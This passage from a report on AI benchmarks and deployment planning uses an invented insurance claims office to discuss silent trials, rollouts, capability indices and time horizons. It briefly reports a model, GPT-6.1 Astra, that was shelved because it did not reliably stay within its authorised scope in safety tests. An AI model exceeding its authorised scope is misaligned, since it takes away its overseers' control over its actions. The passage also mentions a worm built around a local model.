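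An insurer could make a similar mistake with its timesheets. Suppose its claims office uses a system with a 70% success rate, and busy assessors cut their reviews from 15 minutes to 8. They now miss 20% of bad drafts instead of 10%. Recorded staff time falls from 31 minutes a claim to 22, which looks like an improvement. But when missed errors are included, the total rises from 49 minutes to 58, and nearly all of the saving from using the system is gone. The office would notice only if it rechecked some of the approved claims.

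He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality as human review declined, but their measures could not detect every defect. They advise companies to set targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, as well as for output.

### Whole jobs in the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI systems can complete whole freelance jobs. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test has 240 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including floor plans, animations, data reports and sound editing. Human evaluators compare each AI system's work with a professional's work on the same project and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The professionals took a mean of 28.9 hours per project and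 a median of 11.5.

At launch in October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. By late October, the Scale Labs leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, one project apart. *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the 10 November leaderboard.

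Better models explain only part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. At launch, each system could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The evaluators had also switched to stronger harnesses and added a second agent to criticise each result before the first agent submitted it. With these changes included, 15.8% is a fair estimate of what a client could obtain in July.

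Before acting on a success rate, a client also needs to calculate the break-even rate. If reviewers miss nothing and the price of the AI is ignored, that rate is r/H. A 29-hour project that takes two hours to inspect would need a success rate of about 7%, compared with 25% for the office's coverage assessments. But the price of the AI can matter. If Fable 5 had used its full $150 on every project, each accepted result would have cost about $950, more than the average project's price of $633. The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as saving nothing, but a client would still have paid for the attempt and spent time checking it.

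The projects in the index exclude work that involves talking to the client, so they don't test whether AI could chase customers for documents, as a claims office has to. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the index and similar tests to correlate with real usefulness, but say the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

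In the index's July results, success did not fall as projects got longer, and the systems still could not do some short jobs, such as transcribing music. The office should therefore not assume that its quickest claims are the safest to hand over.

### A collection of 28 failures

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which systems did well on a benchmark but failed to provide what their users needed. In one, a hospital prediction system missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. In another, a legal research tool gave false information for a third of queries.

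They attribute the failures to three recurring faults. Some evaluators measured a convenient substitute, such as predicted healthcare costs instead of patients' needs. Others measured how well people performed while using the AI, but not what they could do afterwards. Averages also hid poor results for particular groups.

Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic, but their collection of cases can't establish this. They include only failures and don't explain how they chose them, so the cases can show how systems fail but not how often. Several of the systems, including the sepsis model, are not generative AI, and one entry rests mainly on memory research that predates generative AI. The paper is also careless in places. It gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24, and its table describes the sepsis model's external results as reasonable.

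The cases are still useful as a list of things to look for. A claims office could, for example, check whether assessors who have relied on drafts for a year can still assess claims as well without them. Mondal and Bhardwaj also point out that monitoring after launch finds harm only once it has begun, which is a good reason to try the system on live work before anyone acts on its output.

### A silent trial on live claims

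In a silent trial, the system drafts assessments for claims as they arrive, but the assessors work as usual and never see the drafts. Senior colleagues grade the drafts later. This shows whether the system does as well on live claims as it did on the test, without any risk to customers.

In the invented example, the office grades drafts for 200 live claims, which takes 50 hours.

| Type of claim (invented) | Success in the test | Success in the silent trial |
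|---|---|---|
| Escape of water | 26 of 48 (54%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) |
| Theft | 14 of 30 (47%) | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| Storm and flood | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
| Accidental damage | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Liability for injured visitors | 1 of 6 (17%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| All claims | 54 of 120 (45%) | 79 of 200 (39.5%) |

The overall fall of 5.5 points is well within the margin of error of about 11 points either way. The fall for storm claims only just exceeds its own margin, and one such difference among five claim types is not very surprising. The office reads the transcripts before drawing a conclusion.

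The office finds that the claims software stores surveyors' photographs in a format the system cannot open. A colleague had converted the photographs in the test files by hand. When the office converts the photographs in the 34 failed storm claims and reruns them, eight pass. The success rate for storm claims rises to 35%, close to the test result. The model was no worse than the test had suggested, and the shortfall came mainly from its connection to the claims software.

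A silent trial cannot measure review time or missed errors, since nobody reviews the drafts before a decision. The office can estimate both by giving ordinary assessors a mixture of good and bad drafts that senior colleagues have already graded. Suppose the assessors approve 6 of 60 bad drafts, or 10%. The 95% interval runs from about 5% to 20%, so the break-even success rate could be from 48% to 73%. The office needs more bad drafts to narrow this range. Assessors may also read more carefully when they know someone is checking, so the true share of missed errors may be higher.

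### A limited rollout with a comparison group

A score of 45% gives the office no reason to go beyond the silent trial unless its audit finds many errors in its staff's own work. If a later system scores 70% in the test and does about as well in its silent trial, the office can let assessors use its drafts on some claims and compare these with claims they handle alone.

Software should assign the claims at random. If the office asked for volunteers, the keenest assessors would probably come forward, and their claims might go faster even without the system. In a study by He and colleagues, the developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than their coworkers before they started using it. Comparing claims before and after the launch would also be unreliable, because the mix of claims changes with the seasons.

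The office expects to save about 11 minutes a claim. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of 40 minutes, the number of claims it needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that saving is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 40² / 11² = 207

Assigning individual claims means each assessor works both with and without drafts, so differences between assessors don't distort the comparison. But an assessor who picks up a habit from the drafts may carry it over to claims without them. Assigning whole teams would reduce that problem but would leave only a few teams to compare.

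The rollout also has to last long enough. In He and colleagues' study, developers gained much less when they started using AI than after nine months. Reviewing a draft probably takes less practice than working with a coding agent, but the office should still report the first months separately and continue until the results settle.

The comparison should count every claim assigned to the system, even if the assessor ignored the draft. Leaving those out would remove the claims on which people found the system least useful. Costly errors may go unnoticed until a customer complains months later, so senior colleagues should recheck a random sample of closed claims from both groups without knowing which had drafts. The claims that assessors handle alone also show whether their skills are declining.

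Before the rollout starts, the office writes down its forecast so that nobody can adjust it afterwards.

| Invented results | Forecast | Rollout, where assessors used the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 68% |
| Review time | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Bad drafts that reviewers missed | 10% | 10% |
| Expected time per claim | 49.2 minutes | 55.5 minutes |
| Saving per claim | 10.8 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

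The saving is 6.3 minutes smaller than the forecast. Slower reviews account for 4 of those minutes and the lower success rate for the other 2.3. Assessors also used the draft on only 60% of the claims assigned to the system. If ignoring a draft takes them no time, the average saving over all those claims is 2.7 minutes, a quarter of the forecast, even though the test score was nearly right.

### Finding the cause of a shortfall

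A disappointing rollout can have several causes that need different remedies.

| Cause | How the office can recognise it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The system fails even with every document and its best settings | A better model, or leaving those claims to people |
| Integration | The failed claim passes once someone supplies the missing file or fixes the software | Repairing the connection |
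| Review capacity | Reviews get slower, or rechecks find more missed errors as volume rises | More reviewers, fewer drafts or better checking tools |
| Adoption | Assessors ignore drafts that senior colleagues would approve | Training, time to practise or a change in the process |

The office can tell capability failures from integration failures by rerunning failed claims under the best conditions it can arrange, as it did with the storm photographs. Some failures will have both causes. Scale Labs' analysis of early failures on the Remote Labor Index found poor quality in 45.6% of them and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. A better model might avoid the file problems, but so might a simple program that checks whether a file opens.

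Staff may have good reasons for not adopting a tool. An assessor who has found two bad drafts in a morning, for example, may stop reading them. At the company that He and colleagues describe, output barely changed when management announced the target, and rose only as individual developers began using the tools. Giving staff time to learn which drafts to trust would therefore probably achieve more than telling them to use the drafts.

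The distinction also matters for the office's plans, because a new model will not save time on every claim. In the invented rollout, raising the success rate from 68% to 80% would cut the expected time by almost 14 minutes on each claim where assessors used the draft. It would save no time on the claims where they ignored it, unless better drafts persuaded them to use it.

One rollout is not enough to show whether the test predicts results well in general. Each time the office changes systems, it should record the test score, the forecast and the result in use. If scores rise from one system to the next but success on live claims does not, the test no longer resembles the work and needs new files. If both rise but the time per claim stays the same, the office should check its reviewers' workload before looking for another model.

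OpenAI advises businesses to keep sampling a system's real outputs after launch, to send ambiguous or costly cases to experts, and to add their verdicts to the evaluation. The claims office should score those cases separately from its random sample, as it does with its tasks from past failures.

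## Why a test of today's models misleads a plan

A test score can match the results in use and still be a poor basis for a plan, because both describe the current system. The claims office would launch the process nine months after its test and keep it for three years. The models and their prices will change in that time.

### The delay between the test and the work

The office will judge its plan by the time it saves between month 9 and month 45. Using the figures from its break-even calculation, the saving on each claim, in minutes, is

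60 − T = 114p − 69

where p is the success rate when the assessor handles the claim. At 45%, this is a loss of 17.7 minutes. Each extra percentage point of success is worth 1.14 minutes, whatever the starting point. If the number of claims per month stays the same, the average saving over the three years therefore depends only on the average success rate over those years. If the success rate rises by g points a month, that average is the rate in the middle month, month 27:

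average success rate = 45 + 27g

This reaches the break-even rate of 60.5% when g is about 0.57 points a month, or 7 points a year.

| Monthly rise (invented) | Success rate at launch | Average over three years | Average saving per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% | −17.7 minutes |
| 0.5 points | 49.5% | 58.5% | −2.3 minutes |
| 1 point | 54% | 72% | 13.1 minutes |

If the success rate rises by 1 point a month, the office would still lose time by using the system on launch day, but the plan as a whole would be worthwhile. A steady rise is a simplification because success rates tend to jump when a new model comes out, and the office does not yet know which row is most likely. If it enters 45% for every month, it assumes the top row is right without checking.

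The office probably couldn't keep using the model it tested throughout a three-year plan. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 and will not retire it before 9 November 2027. An office that tested it on release day and launched nine months later would have only three months of assured service. The replacement may also need new code. Fable 5.2, for instance, returns an error if a program forces it to use a particular tool, which can break software written for older Claude models.

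Developers will release many replacements before the launch. The Indian newspaper article *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. At that rate, the four companies would release about 37 more between the office's test and its launch, although many would be smaller or cheaper versions of others.

Model prices can rise as well as fall. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1, while Google's introductory price for Gemini 4 Carbon was due to double at the end of November. A lower price alone would not make the claims office's project viable, because even its best configuration fell just short of break-even, but a lower price combined with a small gain in capability could.

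An office that treats the system's failing score as permanent may reject the project and not reconsider it for three years, or hire permanent assessors to clear a backlog that a later system could have handled. It may also make the less obvious mistake of designing the process around a weakness that disappears before launch. Suppose the system loses track of long policies, and the office spends the nine months building software that cuts each policy into short extracts. If the next model reads long policies well, the software is unnecessary and may even remove a clause the model would have found.

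Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, says in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that workarounds of this kind may improve performance by 10% to 20%, but that the gain disappears with the next model. The office's conversion of surveyors' photographs would still help, because even a much better model can't assess damage from a file it can't open.

### How fast scores have risen

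ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, came out in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% before the end of that month. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. These scores all come from ARC Prize's minimal harness, so they exclude the much higher results Astra achieved with OpenAI's own features.

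Some people who follow the field closely did not expect this. In July, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would put the benchmark out of use by the end of the year. In OpenAI's preferred harness, that happened by September. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even once they could solve the games. But with OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels.

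The scoring rule exaggerates the speed of the improvement. For a level that a system completes, the credit is roughly

(moves a typical person needs / moves the system needs)²

Halving the number of moves a system needs quadruples its score. A system that needs four times as many moves as a person scores about 6%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%. A system can therefore improve steadily for months while its score stays close to zero, and then appear to improve suddenly.

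Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on puzzles of the same type. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the bad game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Both accept that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall, so at least part of the gain was general.

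Scores in mathematics rose similarly over a longer period. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems maintained by Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% fourteen months later. The two scores come from different versions of the set. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't account for the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the rest.

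Nobody can calculate from these results how much models will improve at coverage assessments. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and a mathematical proof is easier to check than a judgement about a leaking pipe. Broader measures, such as time horizons, have risen less abruptly. But the scores do rule out the assumption that if every system fails a task today, every system will still fail it in a year.

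### Benchmarks that go out of use

Fast progress also saturates the benchmarks that a plan might rely on. ARC-AGI-1, the first version of ARC Prize's benchmark, appeared in 2019 and remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and models were scoring above 90% on it by July 2026. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after that version came out.

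Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, lists 14 evaluations as "legacy". Researchers cited in earlier sections used two of them, LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, in 2026. Four of the nine tests in the company's current index are newer or harder editions of legacy tests.

This causes trouble for a plan to "reconsider when the best model reaches 80%" on a public benchmark. Two years later, nobody may be running that edition, and a model that scores 60% on its harder successor could be better than one that scored 80% on the original. The office avoids this problem by keeping its own 120 files and grading rules unchanged alongside any new tests.

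A model's benchmark score can also rise because the model was trained on similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on so many puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 that the models needed less reasoning to solve new ones. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated the number 3 as green in its reasoning, although the prompt neither named the benchmark nor said which colour each number stood for. Its training data must have contained such puzzles, but this does not show how much they raised its score.

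### Models that outsiders cannot test

An office often can't test the best model that exists. Developers test models internally for weeks or months before release, and may then sell them only to selected customers, as TecAdmin reports Anthropic is doing with Claude Mythos 5.2.

A claims office can largely ignore models it cannot buy, except as a hint of what may go on sale later. But a hospital's security team has to withstand attacks that use any model its attackers can obtain. Attackers may steal access to a restricted model or wait for an open one that anybody can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

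Open models may soon be nearly as useful as today's leading closed models. In *When will language models be good enough?* (July 2026), machine learning researcher Colin Raffel refers to many reports that, with a good harness, open models running on modest consumer hardware were approaching the usefulness of the leading closed models of late 2025. He also mentions a computer worm that apparently used a fairly mediocre local model inside a sophisticated harness. A security team that tested the same model in a simple harness would probably have underestimated the threat.

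Governments face a longer delay than the claims office, since a law can take years to pass and stay in force for many more. If officials test only the models on sale while they draft it, they will write rules for systems that few people still use when the law takes effect. To assess unreleased models, they depend on the access or information the developer provides. A developer's good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a new internal test. That same month, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

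### The case for building ahead

Cherny advises founders to build for the models expected in six months, by looking for tasks that current models do badly and the next ones are likely to do well. Because building a product takes months, a team that designs for today's model will launch something out of date, and will have spent part of that time on workarounds that are no longer needed.

In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, gives similar advice with a horizon of three to six months. His team kept having to remove software it had built to compensate for a model's weaknesses. His colleague Austin Ray calls this approach a bet on speed, because measures that make a weak model work well now will soon slow the team down.

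Cherny adds that experience can mislead people about what models can do. He was once studying data by hand to find a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory. A colleague asked Claude Code to find it, and it wrote a small tool to analyse the data and found the leak sooner. Cherny had underestimated Claude Code even though he created it, and a claims manager who last tried AI a year ago will almost certainly underestimate it too.

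Anthropic sells models, so it gains when customers build products that will need its next model. The Ramp interview appears on Anthropic's website, which is unlikely to feature a customer whose bet failed. Anthropic's staff may also be able to try a model before customers can, which makes a six-month bet safer for them.

Claude Code's history only partly supports the advice. Cherny built a prototype in September 2024, when the model could barely write code. When Anthropic released Claude Code the following February, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code, and he wrote most of the rest by hand. The model later became good at coding, as Anthropic had hoped, but not within those five months. A manager who had cut programming staff in September to match the expected improvement would have had too few programmers in February.

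The prototype was also useful almost at once, and a colleague was using it for his work within days of receiving it. Others used it to run routine commands and to write unit tests (short programs that check pieces of code), where mistakes mattered less. The bet also risked little work, because one person built a simple program in a text terminal to avoid designing an interface. Cherny says that about half of his ideas are bad. He can tolerate that because he usually finds out quickly and loses little. An insurer can't tolerate that rate when it reorganises a department.

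### The case for building on what exists

Other advisers say the office should plan only around capability that it can measure and buy. *The AI Roadmap Priced In a Model That Doesn't Exist Yet*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that a team controls its own code but not when a supplier releases a model, and the supplier has never promised a date. A plan that needs an unreleased model therefore has a dependency that nobody has accounted for, and the post notes that no company would design hardware around a chip without a delivery date.

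A new model may also be worse at the task the team needs it for. According to the post, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, many users found it weaker at their tasks than the model it replaced, and the company had to back away from moving everyone over. The post also says that many supposed limits of AI are faults in how a team finds documents or writes prompts, which waiting for a better model will not fix. Its rule is that the product has to work without a better model, and any improvement should be a bonus.

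Raffel reaches a similar conclusion for another reason. He doubts that further gains will always be worth their cost. He compares language models with airliners, which still look much like the Boeing 747 of the 1960s because supersonic flight was too expensive for what it offered. He cites an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training leading models rises about fivefold each year. At that rate, the cost would rise roughly 400-fold over the claims office's 45 months. Developers could hardly sustain that, so it is very risky to plan on progress in the last year matching the pace of 2026.

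Raffel thinks that for many tasks it is better to invest in systems built around models that are already good enough. He describes a case in which Claude Fable, asked to fix a small display fault, built a testing framework before changing two lines. He suggests that a weaker model with the right tools would have done the job better. Similarly, at the claims office, eight failed storm claims passed once the system could open the photographs.

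But even an office that takes this advice should expect some change. Raffel also cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Suppliers may not pass on all of that saving, but a configuration that costs too much today could become affordable before the plan ends.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this caution but also shows its limit. A company that had scheduled an October launch around the model would have had nothing to launch and no grounds for complaint, since OpenAI had no obligation to release it by a given date. However, according to TecAdmin, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the shelved model was due. A delay of that length would ruin a product tied to one date in October but would hardly affect a process that runs for three years. A single case can't show how long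 delays usually last, and the next could be much longer.

The model that arrived was also not better than the last one in every way. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi found it extremely good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and reported that most feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do to make its models pleasant to work with. This supports the warning that a planner cannot choose in advance what will improve.

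### What the office can undo

In practice the two camps agree on much. Cherny's product did something useful from the start, and Sengottuvelu admits that Ramp's product must work today or Ramp will have no business. The tianpan.co post recommends building the harness and the tests early so that a team can try each new model in an afternoon. An office could follow both camps by connecting the system to its claims software and keeping its files ready, even though the current model fails.

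They disagree about commitments that are worthwhile only if models improve. Suppose the claims office signs a three-year contract with a minimum number of drafts and doesn't replace assessors who leave. If the success rate stays at 45%, the office loses 17.7 minutes on every claim and no longer has the staff to return to the old process. An office that could leave the contract after one month would lose a thirty-sixth as much time. Building ahead is therefore reasonable when an office can stop early with little loss, but much harder to justify otherwise.

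Relying only on tests of today's models can also lead to commitments that are hard to reverse. If the office hires ten permanent assessors because the system failed its test, it is assuming that models will not improve enough to matter. The office would do better to compare the contract and the hiring by how much each would cost to undo if its assumption about AI proved wrong. Temporary staff might cost more per month but would leave the office free to change its plan.

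### Progress that misses some tasks

Reversibility matters less if the office can be confident that newer models will do better at its own work. AISI found that newer models do worse on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, which suggests that general progress does not guarantee this. AISI has not yet published the work behind this figure, and some of the declines may be chance. Still, even 10% would matter to an office that has built its process around particular tasks a model does well.

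Of the claims office's 120 files, 10% is 12 files. Suppose a new system completes 30 files that the old one failed, but fails 12 that the old one completed. The total rises from 54 to 72, or from 45% to 60%, and a report to the board would probably include only the rise. If assessors had learnt to skim those 12 kinds of draft because they had always been sound, they could now miss more errors than before.

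A model can also lead overall while lagging in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields, including law and finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most effect and left out others such as government and real estate. They also say that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A higher score on their benchmark would therefore be limited evidence about routine household claims.

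*The demand for frontier intelligence* (OpenAI, December 2026) compares benchmark gains with businesses' later use of models. OpenAI's economists sorted GDPval tasks by department and measured how much GPT-5.6 improved on GPT-5.5 in each. They then compared these gains with the growth in each department's share of requests sent to OpenAI's most capable models. Across 19 departments, the correlation was 0.34, so differences in benchmark gains accounted for about 12% of the variation in growth (0.34 squared).

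OpenAI concludes that benchmarks may help forecast usage but leave out much of what drives it. But with only 19 departments, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, assuming the departments are independent, so benchmarks and usage may not be related at all. Higher usage also doesn't necessarily mean a model is more useful, since people may send it more requests when they have to correct its answers.

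The office can gather its own evidence by running each new model on the same files and recording the results by type of claim. If several models in a row do better on escape of water but none does better on liability, the office has a reason to expect further progress on escape of water and to keep staffing liability claims. With only 30 liability files, it would miss small gains, and one new model that suddenly completes half of them would be enough reason to reconsider the plan for liability.

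## Forecasting by extending measured trends

The monthly rises of 0.5 and 1 point that the claims office tried were guesses. To estimate the rise instead, the office needs scores from several successive models on the same files and a rule for extrapolating from them. In the invented example, the office has also run two older models on its 120 files, with the same harness and 200,000-token limit. They completed 22 files (18%) and 36 files (30%), and the current model completed 54 (45%).

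A capability index is a better scale for comparing these models than release date, because developers release weak and strong models in the same month. The index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The three invented models score 143, 150 and 157 on Epoch AI's index.

### Why a straight line through percentages fails

The simplest forecast is a straight line through the three scores. It rises by 1.9 percentage points for each index point and soon reaches impossible scores.

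| Index score (invented example) | Straight line | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | −7% | 6% |
| 157 | 44% | 45% |
| 171 | 71% | 75% |
| 185 | 98% | 92% |
| 199 | 124% | 98% |

The logistic curve never goes below 0% or above 100%. It works with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), instead of the success rate p. At 45% the odds are 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds rises by the same amount, b, for every index point:

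ln(p / (1 − p)) = b(x − x₅₀)

which is the same as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − x₅₀)))

Here x is the model's index score and x₅₀ is the score at which a model would complete half the files. For the office's three results, b is about 0.092 and x₅₀ is about 159.

This shape makes sense when tasks vary in difficulty. A weak model completes only the easiest files. As models improve, they complete the many medium-difficulty files, and the score climbs quickly. After that, only a few hard files remain, so the score climbs slowly. On the office's curve, one more index point adds about 2.3 percentage points when the score is near 50%, but less than half a percentage point when it is near 95%.

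For scores between about 20% and 80%, the two methods give similar answers, so a straight line works well enough for short-range forecasts. The curve assumes that a good enough model would complete every file, although senior colleagues might approve only 90% of the assessors' own work. It is also little help in forecasting tasks on which every model scores close to zero, such as the office's liability claims, because a slow start looks much the same whether the steep part is six months or three years away.

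### How an index combines many benchmarks

No single benchmark can place models released over several years on one scale, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models score near 100% on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) links benchmarks through the models that were tested on more than one of them. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can then be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks.

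Their equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Each benchmark has its own logistic curve, of the same form as the office's. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and an α of 3. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 23% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 88%.

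A program searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The data alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's public index uses the same method on a different scale, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

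A single number describes most models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on that number accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The predictions were less accurate for models with an unusual mix of strengths. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models fell short of theirs on GeoBench, which involves images.

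Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. None of the benchmarks resembles a coverage assessment. The office can use the index to forecast its own scores only if those scores have so far risen with the index.

### Linking the office's files to the index

In the invented example, the office can work out how much better a model must be to reach its break-even rate of 60.5%. Going from 45% to 60.5% raises the log-odds by 0.63, from −0.20 to 0.43. Each index point adds 0.092, so the office needs a model that scores about 6.8 points higher than the current one. Epoch AI reported in a September 2026 data insight that the best index score rises by about 14 points a year. At that rate, such a model would arrive in about six months.

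Small changes to the calculation move that date a long way.

| Change to the calculation (invented example) | Months until 60.5% |
|---|---|
| No change | 6 |
| The current model's true success rate is 54% | 2.5 |
| The current model's true success rate is 36% | 9 |
| The slope is half as steep | 12 |
| The curve levels off at 70% | 9.5 |
| The curve levels off at 60% | Never |

The success rates of 36% and 54% are the ends of the 95% interval around the office's 45%, so sampling error in that one score is enough to make the forecast range from 2.5 to 9 months. If the errors in the three scores are independent, sampling error alone could also put the slope anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.13.

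The last row of the table is the most worrying, because the office's data cannot rule it out. A curve that levels off at 60% passes within 1.5 percentage points of all three scores, and each score has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points. Success rates could level off if the supplier's token limit cut off the longer files regardless of which model was used.

A backtest, which gives a forecasting method only past data and compares its forecast with what followed, would give the office little reassurance. A curve through the two older models' scores predicts 45% for the current model, exactly what it scored. But given the sampling error in the two older scores, the prediction could have ranged from about 25% to 67%, so the exact match was luck. With only three points, the office can also barely estimate how far a typical model strays from the curve. The fourth model might, for example, be unusually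 good at mathematics and no better at reading policies.

Testing more models would improve the forecast more than repeating runs of the same three. The office can test older models while suppliers still offer them, and include models from several developers. It should run them all in the same configuration, since AISI found that a small token budget makes progress look slower. When a new model comes out, the office can look up its index score and write down a prediction before running the files. After five or six predictions, it will have its own record of how large the errors usually are.

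### How well the index's trend has held up

The six-month estimate also depends on the index continuing to rise by 14 points a year. To backtest their own version, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the capability scores of the best models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it for a year. The models that followed scored slightly above the line, probably because developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

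Ho and colleagues chose this date because it was the hardest for their method, so a small error is encouraging. But this is one forecast made one year ahead, and the office's plan ends 45 months after its test.

With later data included, the best models appear to have improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. A forecaster who kept using the old rate for a year after the change would have been about 0.34 units too low, or about a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But changes of speed are hard to recognise as they happen. In simulated data with no acceleration, the team's method still reported one 38% of the time on average, so two strong releases in a row are not enough reason for an office to double its forecast rate.

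The trend also describes the best model from any developer. When Ho and colleagues wrote, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. An office whose contract ties it to one supplier may have to wait about four months longer.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. It is easier to picture than an index score, which doesn't show what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which METR calculates in three steps.

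1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
2. The model attempts every task several times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

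For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives the chance of success as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. Those values are close to METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6. The same model's horizon can therefore be half a day or little more than an hour, depending on how reliable the model has to be.

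Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters describe the trend by its doubling time:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Suppose a model has an 80% horizon of 48 minutes and a manager wants to know when models will reach 8 hours, a full working day. That is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon, depending on where the trend starts.

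| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Time from 48 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
| 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |

Using these figures for an 80% horizon assumes that the 80% and 50% horizons grow at the same rate. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports very similar trends for the two.

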